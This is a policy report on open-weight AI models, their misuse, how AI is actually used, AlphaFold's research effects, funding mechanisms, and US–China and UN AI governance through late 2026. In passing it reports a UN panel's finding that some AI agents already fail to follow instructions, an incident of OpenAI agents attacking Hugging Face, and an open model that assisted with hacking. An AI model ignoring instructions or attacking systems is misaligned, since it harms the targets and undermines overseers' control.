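The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Some open models don't refuse much to begin with. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best American models.

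The clearest documented harm from open models is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined images posted over one month on a single dark-web forum and found nearly 3,000 AI-generated ones that broke British law on such material. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline without being detected. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence, even though Meta's licence prohibited this.

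People misuse closed models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic could investigate and ban the accounts because the attackers were using its servers. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have noticed. Published cases therefore probably make closed models look worse, compared with open ones, than they are.

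The important question for policy is how much more harm a release lets people do than they already could with closed models, older open models and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found that most studies hadn't made this comparison. OpenAI made it before releasing gpt-oss, by training the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. It found that the resulting model was still weaker than its closed model o3 and added little in biology to what existing open models could do. OpenAI had an interest in that result, though few other developers have published a similar test.

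Comparing a new model with existing open models has a weakness, since each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten successive releases could each add little but together add a lot.

Newer models have raised the risk most clearly in hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes had become public but before users received them. This was a test, but at that price more people could attempt such attacks.

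Defenders use these models as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts how GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Zuckerberg's claim that defenders gain more than attackers is most plausible for large technology companies, which have the staff to find and fix their own weaknesses.

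AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models will match the April 2026 jump in hacking ability sometime between August and November 2026. A browser maker can use those months well, but a small hospital with old software may not know it has a problem.

Open models have so far brought widespread but mostly modest benefits, such as lower prices, private use and better tools for some neglected languages. Apart from abusive images, the documented harm has also been limited. This record is a good argument against restricting small or older models, but a much weaker one against restricting the next large release, because open models capable of serious hacking have existed only since about the middle of 2026 and a mistaken release could not be undone.

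### What governments have decided

American policy has favoured open models under both recent presidents. A Commerce Department agency advised the government in 2024 to monitor them, not restrict them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged companies to release them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House set up a voluntary review of new models in August 2026 but exempted American open-weight ones. The review covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and officials might add open models if those make a similar leap (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). For now, the review leaves out the models that a company couldn't withdraw after release, which is tolerable only while American open models stay well behind closed ones.

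Chinese models worry Washington more. In January 2025 the US government put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, on its trade blacklist. The listing restricts the American technology the company can buy but doesn't stop Americans from using its models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how, by mid-October 2026, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over the distillation allegations and had relied on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. In November officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once weights are public, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

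The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model's weights, structure and instructions for use under a free licence. They still have to publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro's training used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below that threshold, but the European Commission can also designate models below it as having systemic risk.

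China's position matters most because its companies supply most of the leading open models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them. Officials had already discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

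On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests for the most capable models. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or design if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which used about a tenth of that compute, would not meet the first test, but Kimi K3 would meet the second.

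The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and new open releases could get a licence almost as soon as the company applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models online. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

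The licence might therefore change little in ordinary times. But it would notify officials before a release, the only time they can stop one. An automatic licence also may not stay automatic if relations with the United States get worse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. Small models such as those Sunbird adapted for Ugandan languages would probably remain free to export. Users abroad who want the largest Chinese models face more uncertainty and have few equally capable open alternatives.

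## Whether openness or cooperation changes what AI is used for

A general AI system is built for many uses, whether a company publishes it or several states develop it together. The developer decides how capable the system is and perhaps who may use it. To use it in treating patients, a hospital also needs money, usable records, staff who know when to trust its answers, and permission to act on them. Without these, it matters little to patients whether the system came from a company or a treaty organisation.

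Some people think developers have more influence than this, because they choose which capabilities to build first. Since 2002 Bostrom has argued that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and MacAskill's project would try to do this with AI. Both views have some evidence, though the figures on everyday use mostly support the view that developers have less influence.

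### What people use chatbots for

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). They use it mostly for practical guidance, help with writing, or information. The fastest-growing use is making and analysing images and other media, which reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image tool.

Health is a fairly common subject of ChatGPT messages. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that more than 5% of them concern health care. But these include requests for help with understanding a medical bill or appealing an insurer's refusal, and 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week are about health insurance. Such help can be valuable, but it isn't work on curing disease.

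Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its model Claude by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. A report on malaria control and a report on quarterly sales would both count as documents, so these categories reveal little about purpose. Other counts come closer:

| Data | Largest uses | Nearest figure for a social problem |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT messages, 2026** | Practical guidance, writing, finding information | Health care, over 5% |
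| **Claude Cowork, an office agent, May 2026** | Business operations 33.4%, drafting 16.4% | Research of all kinds, 6.4% |
| **Scientists' sessions with Claude, August–September 2026** | Computer science 11.9%, engineering 8.4% | Medicine, 7.7% |

The Cowork figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* (2026), and those for scientists from IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026). If medicine's share of research were the same in Cowork as among scientists, medical research would make up about 0.5% of Cowork sessions. This is a rough estimate, since "research" in an office probably includes a lot of market research. Most countries spend no more than a few per cent of their income on research of every kind, so few users are in a position to do medical research, and a small share doesn't prove that it is neglected.

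Neither company's headline figures include a share for climate change or poverty. The counts also give a homework question the same weight as a conversation that leads to a new drug, and they leave out specialised systems like AlphaFold. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and its coding tool Codex, so it misses most organisations that might use AI on a large scale. Both companies are also reporting on their own customers, and the software they use to classify conversations can misread them. The figures are good enough to show that most chatbot use is ordinary office work, study and personal advice, but not how much AI contributes to solving any social problem.

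Even among scientists, AI use is concentrated where the technology already works well. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Researchers spend 28.6% of their working time gathering data, but only 11.5% of their Claude sessions are for that task. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked gathering data and developing ideas higher in importance to their results. Some data gathering, such as drawing blood, is physical work that a chatbot cannot do.

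Use also varies greatly between countries. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. Australia scores 6.40 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026), so use per working-age person is about 46 times as high in Australia. OpenAI reports that parts of Latin America and Africa are catching up in ChatGPT use. If so, the gains may spread more widely even though nobody has directed AI toward poverty.

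These numbers come from closed models. Much less is known about how people use open ones, because those who run a model on their own computers don't report what they ask it. OpenRouter published one of the few comparisons in December 2025. About half of the text that open models processed there was role-play, and programming came second. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people freed from a company's rules will turn to neglected problems.

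### What researchers did with AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best case for the view that openness can change what AI is used for. Google DeepMind built it for a single scientific problem, then gave away the code and a database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures. A protein's structure helps researchers work out what it does and how a drug might attach to it. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

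Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined what researchers did with AlphaFold's predictions. They used a database of about 547,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those 8% but provided a first structure for the rest. If AlphaFold affected later research, the number of papers about the second group should have grown faster after 2021.

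Basic research on the newly revealed proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the others, with the increase reaching 35–40% by 2024. Before 2021, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Papers about the newly revealed proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that some other event caused the change. Research on how these proteins relate to disease rose too, mostly from 2023 onward.

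The percentages sound larger than they are, because researchers had written 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein about the first group. Hill and Stein also found no sign that early drug research had followed. Tests of whether possible drugs attach to the newly revealed proteins didn't increase relative to tests on the others. This result is uncertain, partly because drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished, but it is plausible, because a company can't tell from a structure alone whether blocking a protein would help a patient.

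A second study is more positive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than comparable researchers who didn't. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, though the researchers themselves saw no such increase. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods. The lab calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

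Hill and Stein found that the total number of new experimental structures hardly changed. This result and the 45–49% gain among adopters can both be true if the most productive researchers adopted AlphaFold first, or if adopters gained while others did less. The first explanation would mean that AlphaFold didn't cause some of the gain. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers by their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but couldn't match them on ambition or on plans not yet carried out.

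AlphaFold also seems to have helped researchers return to old questions more than it gave them new ones. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) traced ideas through structural biology papers and concluded that AlphaFold mainly revived nearly dormant topics. Reviving old topics could be very useful for neglected diseases, where a lack of money or methods may have stopped earlier work.

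None of this isolates the effect of openness, because nobody knows what would have happened if DeepMind had built the same system and sold access to it. DeepMind and its partner also left viral proteins out of the release for safety reasons, although viruses cause many of the diseases that researchers would like to study.

### Cheaper access to mice

An older case comes closer to isolating the effect of access, because the terms of access changed while the technology stayed the same. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two important methods for making genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox lets researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue, and the other method produces "Onco" mice, which are prone to cancer. Academics needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year.

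In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated new terms that required researchers only to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research using mice covered by the new terms with research using mice that weren't. It counted citations to the paper that first described each mouse, since scientists rarely cite such a paper unless they use the mouse or compare their results with it.

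Research using the newly accessible mice increased significantly. According to Philippe Aghion's slides for the Collège de France, much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had never cited the mouse before, and the new papers used new keywords and appeared in a wider range of journals. Both basic and applied research grew. The agreements also didn't reduce the number of new engineered mice, according to the published version, so there was no sign of the loss of incentive that defenders of patents might expect.

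This is good evidence that access changes what people study, and it is consistent with Williams's finding that Celera's terms held back work on human genes. But Murray and colleagues measured the variety of research, not whether it addressed the most important problems, and some of the new directions may have had little social value. The scientists who benefited also already had laboratories and grants, so the finding may not apply to a clinic that receives a free model but has no budget.

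### Choosing which capabilities come first

DeepMind could build AlphaFold because scientists had spent decades collecting suitable data. By the time AlphaFold was released, they had published about 130,000 different protein structures. At $100,000 each, that is about $13 billion of experimental work, much of it paid for by governments and charities. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that AI can enable progress when a problem is clearly defined and the data already exist. Public funders can therefore influence which capabilities companies build by paying for the data those capabilities require.

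Weather forecasting is an even better example of cooperation changing what AI is used for. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an organisation of several dozen states, maintains a free record of the world's weather going back to 1940. Google, Huawei and others used it to train AI forecasting models. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, using a model from Google and another from the European centre. The states that paid for the weather record hadn't planned this use, but they made it much easier for companies to build something that poor farmers could use.

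The same approach is harder with a general model, because developers can't train a system to reason well only about malaria. They do choose what to emphasise, though, and at present they emphasise coding because it sells well and speeds up their own research. The Decoder (2026) reported that coding was the leading use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. So companies already partly choose the order in which capabilities arrive, but they do so for commercial reasons.

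A government or charity that wants a useful capability sooner can pay for it without anyone else's consent. Delaying a dangerous capability requires competitors to cooperate, since any of them may build it anyway, so it raises all the same problems of agreeing on limits and checking compliance.

### Public programmes and companies' public science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy has to connect federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI systems on one platform, and choose at least 20 national challenges to tackle with it. The priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors. Some of this work could help with disease or climate change, though poverty isn't on the list. The programme directs AI toward specific problems, but one country chooses them for its own benefit.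 *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a discussion among more than 20 physicists, mentions the programme as a sign that national competition over AI in science has become severe.

The foundation Current AI is a more international attempt. Governments, companies and other foundations launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with $400 million in initial commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It supports open data and tools in the public interest, including for health. Its purpose is much closer to what people worried about neglected problems want, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to invest $400 million about every five hours in 2026. The foundation can pay for a valuable dataset but is too small to redirect the industry.

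Public statements of purpose require even less commitment. In July 2026 the new AI for Good Global Commission called for "real-world AI solutions", according to IISD (2026), but a call like this does not provide funding.

Competing companies also produce public science, such as AlphaFold, without a treaty. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors. A successful check shows only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. Mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and decide which results are worth knowing.

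This weakens the argument that competition leads only to secrecy and advertisements. It also shows that a company can be selective about what it shares, since OpenAI published the results but not the model. Mathematics is an attractive subject for a company that wants to demonstrate its system's ability, because it doesn't require trials, factories or paying customers.

Anthropic plans to use its research tool, Claude Science, in its own work on drugs for rare and neglected diseases, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Science, Anthropic’s new AI tool built for researchers?* (2026). It also offered up to 50 outside projects as much as $30,000 each in credits, as The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workspace built specifically for researchers* (2026) reported. The credits total at most $1.5 million, which might pay for determining about 15 protein structures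 by the old experimental methods.

### Paying for chosen uses

Funders who want particular results can also pay for them directly, whoever builds the AI, by offering a prize to the first to meet a published goal. In 2014 a British charity offered one for a fast test that would tell doctors whether a patient needs antibiotics, and a Swedish company won £8 million in 2024. The charity didn't have to guess who would succeed, but competitors had to raise most of the money for their work, which favours those with rich backers.

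In an advance purchase commitment, funders promise to buy a product, or top up what buyers pay for it, if someone develops it and people want it. Public compute programmes give researchers time on chips before they have any results. Governments can reserve this time for chosen problems, as LAION's proposed facility could have done.

An example with invented numbers shows how these tools interact with better AI. Suppose a company is considering a drug for a disease that mostly affects poor people. Finding a candidate would cost $50 million and testing it would cost $150 million. The drug has a 25% chance of working, and if it works, the company would earn $200 million from sales. The company would therefore spend $200 million and earn $50 million on average, for an expected loss of $150 million. Since funders pay only if the drug works, they would have to promise 150 ÷ 0.25 = $600 million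 for the company to break even on average.

| | Average loss without a commitment | Payment on success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| **No help from AI** | $150 million | $600 million |
| **AI finds the candidate for free** | $100 million | $400 million |
| **AI also raises the chance of success to 40%** | $70 million | $175 million |

AI makes the commitment much cheaper here but doesn't make it unnecessary. Free computing or a free model alone would save the company at most the $50 million it costs to find a candidate. The company would still have to pay for the trials, and would lose money. If AI also made trials cheaper, or raised the chance of success to 75% or more, the company could go ahead without help. Optimists about AGI may expect something like that.

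In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a large purchase commitment, pledging $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers agreed to supply poorer countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and received an extra payment on some of the early doses. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder found in 2020 that this vaccine reached children in those countries about five years faster than a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But rich countries already used a pneumococcal vaccine when the programme began, so the case is better evidence that commitments can increase supply than that they can produce an invention.

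### Obstacles after the invention

Thais and colleagues report that progress in physics is mostly limited less by ideas and theories than by the need to design, build and run large experiments to test them. In medicine, Hill and Stein similarly call clinical trials "a formidable bottleneck" and warn that even vast improvements in earlier-stage research wouldn't guarantee large gains in health soon.

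The first malaria vaccine took 34 years to go from creation to a recommendation for wide use. Scientists created it in 1987 and reported in 1997 that it had protected volunteers. Trials in African children and a pilot programme in three countries followed, and the World Health Organization recommended wide use in 2021. An AI system that designed the vaccine in an afternoon might have saved the first ten years, but the later trials and pilot programme would still have taken the other 24.

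Money and rules can greatly shorten the later stages of development, at least in an emergency that threatens rich countries too. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year because governments paid for trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. But poorer countries waited much longer for doses, even though governments had set up an international programme to share them.

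Infrastructure and skills are harder to supply quickly. Around 600 million people in Africa have no electricity at home, and a health worker who can't charge a phone can't make much use of an AI assistant. Hospitals also need staff who can notice when the assistant is wrong. For climate change, many of the necessary inventions already exist. Solar panels are cheap, but in many countries their owners wait years for a grid connection. Connecting them can require permits and voters' acceptance of new power lines, which a more intelligent model can't provide.

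Poverty may be the clearest case, because people often know what would help. During the pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images and phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. In 2022 Emily Aiken and colleagues reported that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the government's other options, which would have chosen recipients by region. More than 100,000 people received payments. A better algorithm might have ranked people more accurately, but the number the programme could help depended on how much donors gave.

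## What governments, companies and publics have accepted so far

A joint AGI project or an agreement on limits requires governments to give up some control, whereas a charity can pay for a useful invention without anyone's permission. The best evidence on whether governments would give up control is what they have already agreed to. By early December 2026 they had agreed to quite a lot, but mostly to talk, share information and train people.

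### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members review the evidence, much as the IPCC does for climate change, but aren't supposed to tell governments what to do. Neither body covers military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

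The panel published a preliminary report in July. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. This supports Scher and colleagues' claim that developers can't yet be sure of controlling their systems, but the panel did not call for a moratorium.

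The panel also cited estimates that the United States owns 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China 15% and all other countries together 10%. If every country except those two accepted a limit on training, the limit would therefore not cover 90% of this computing power.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It ended with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists closing the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children among the recurring themes. Participants also wanted developing countries to be able to develop and shape AI, not just have access to it. That would give groups like the Ugandan language team the influence they now lack. But it would take computing power, data and trained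 people, and a call for investment doesn't oblige anyone to pay for them. Nuclear powers made a similarly open-ended promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, with modest results. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

### A Chinese organisation and an American one

China's prime minister, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that should keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

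SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members of WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and 13 African states. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU country stayed out. A Chinese centre quoted by SESEC estimated that the members have nearly half the world's population, but their populations add up to closer to 40%. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

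WAICO has three main tasks. It will train people and support joint research, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and help the UN pursue its AI and development goals. The second task includes building open-source ecosystems together. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. None of the tasks that SESEC lists involves limiting training runs, inspecting data centres or developing a shared frontier model.

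The matching service is one of the few arrangements between governments that could directly change what people use AI for. A health ministry might use it to find a company willing to adapt an open model to local languages and diseases. The service could also bring Chinese companies new customers. SESEC leaves open whether members will help write WAICO's standards or simply adopt China's. WAICO might also help Togo, one of its members, target emergency payments better, though Togo would still need money for the payments.

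The United States has its own group. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes the declaration as a framework for protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains. No country belongs to both groups. Members of the American group have most of the advanced chips, while WAICO includes far more developing countries, so neither group is well placed to bring the chips and those countries together.

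### Summits, testers and two binding laws

A separate series of summits began in Britain in 2023. The United States and China both attended the first, but governments have not always signed the same documents since:

| Summit | Main result | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and backed a review of the science | Neither the US nor China |
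| **Seoul, May 2024** | 16 companies made safety promises; ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes | China's government |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | US and Britain |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration on access to AI and its social benefits | Neither the US nor China |

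The companies' promises in Seoul came closest to a limit. The signatories, which included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below an intolerable level. But each company sets that level itself and judges whether it has crossed it, and the agreement contains no penalty for developing or releasing the model anyway.

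AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. They compare testing methods and have run joint tests. China isn't a member. Britain's institute tests unreleased models with the developers' consent but can't block a release. A shared way of measuring what a model can do would still help anyone who later wanted to write a treaty, because inspectors would otherwise argue about the test as well as the result.

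The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, goes beyond voluntary promises. It binds any state that ratifies it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. Its signatories include the United States, Britain and the EU. It exempts national security and gives states some choice in how they deal with private companies.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's 27 members could agree on binding rules partly because they already shared a parliament, a court and a market that companies don't want to lose. The United States and China share none of these, so the Act is weak evidence that they could agree on binding rules too.

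### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. Officials would discuss risks and benefits, and the two countries would set up a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

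Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal. Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

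A government also has to know about an incident before it can report one. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to assess them.

The channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent disrupted a country's nuclear command system, a quick explanation might prevent a war, one of the dangers Rendall and colleagues emphasise. But each government would report its own incidents, so the channel can't expose a secret training run and does little to reduce the mistrust that makes limits difficult.

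The Cold War is a more hopeful comparison. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before, and the hotline was probably more a result of that scare than a cause of the treaty. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-Chinese relationship could support.

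### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

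VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. In China's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but in general terms (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The US had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

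Bessent's wording leaves the scope of his rule unclear, because he mentioned both "any" military decisions and "major" actions. A drone that picks its own target might break a rule covering "any" decisions but comply with one covering only "major" actions. He also didn't define involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but may have no real chance to disagree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

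In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that agreement in writing, so it would be much harder to deny than the Shenzhen understanding, though it covers much less.

On the day of the meeting, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026).

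These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Trump seems willing to make limited promises to Xi directly but not to give an international body power over American companies. That position would rule out an inspection agency like those proposed by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues, but it might allow something like the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988, which two governments ran by themselves.

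Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead in AI. The two sides may have been able to agree because a ban on autonomous strikes, unlike a cap on training compute, doesn't require either country to train a weaker model.

Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A written definition of an AI incident, or of human involvement, would be a small but real advance on what the two leaders have agreed so far.

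### What companies have promised

Altman responded quickly to Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported in September that he agreed companies needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, would match the commitment. Musk replied only that Amodei was right.

An evaluator with an employee's access could notice a dangerous test result that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could also help rivals discover cheating sooner. But the company can still release a model over an evaluator's objections unless it has agreed not to, and a promise made by two companies doesn't slow the others.

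On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The press and shareholders can use it as a common standard to hold the signatories to. It doesn't cap training, and no Chinese company signed it.

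On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. According to VOA, he argued that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress has not come close to passing either measure.

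### What the public wants

Opinion polls suggest that voters would accept much stricter rules than their governments have agreed to. The polls below come from Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, from the Future of Life Institute, from YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, and from the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG:

| Poll | Sample | What respondents supported | Share |
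|---|---|---|---|
| **Gallup and SCSP, 2025** | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| **Future of Life Institute, 2025** | 2,000 US adults | Not developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or not at all | 64% |
| **YouGov for ControlAI, 2025** | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing the development of AI smarter than people | 60% |
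| **Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25** | 48,340 people in 47 countries | International laws on AI | 76% |

The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign for limits, so their poll questions deserve a close look. Small changes in wording can affect the results. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause. The research group Rethink Priorities found a narrower majority, with 51% in support and 25% opposed.

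These poll questions are also about fairly painless regulation. Few people object to international laws in the abstract. Support might differ if pollsters asked whether Chinese inspectors should visit American data centres, or whether a treaty would be worth a ten-year delay in new cancer treatments.

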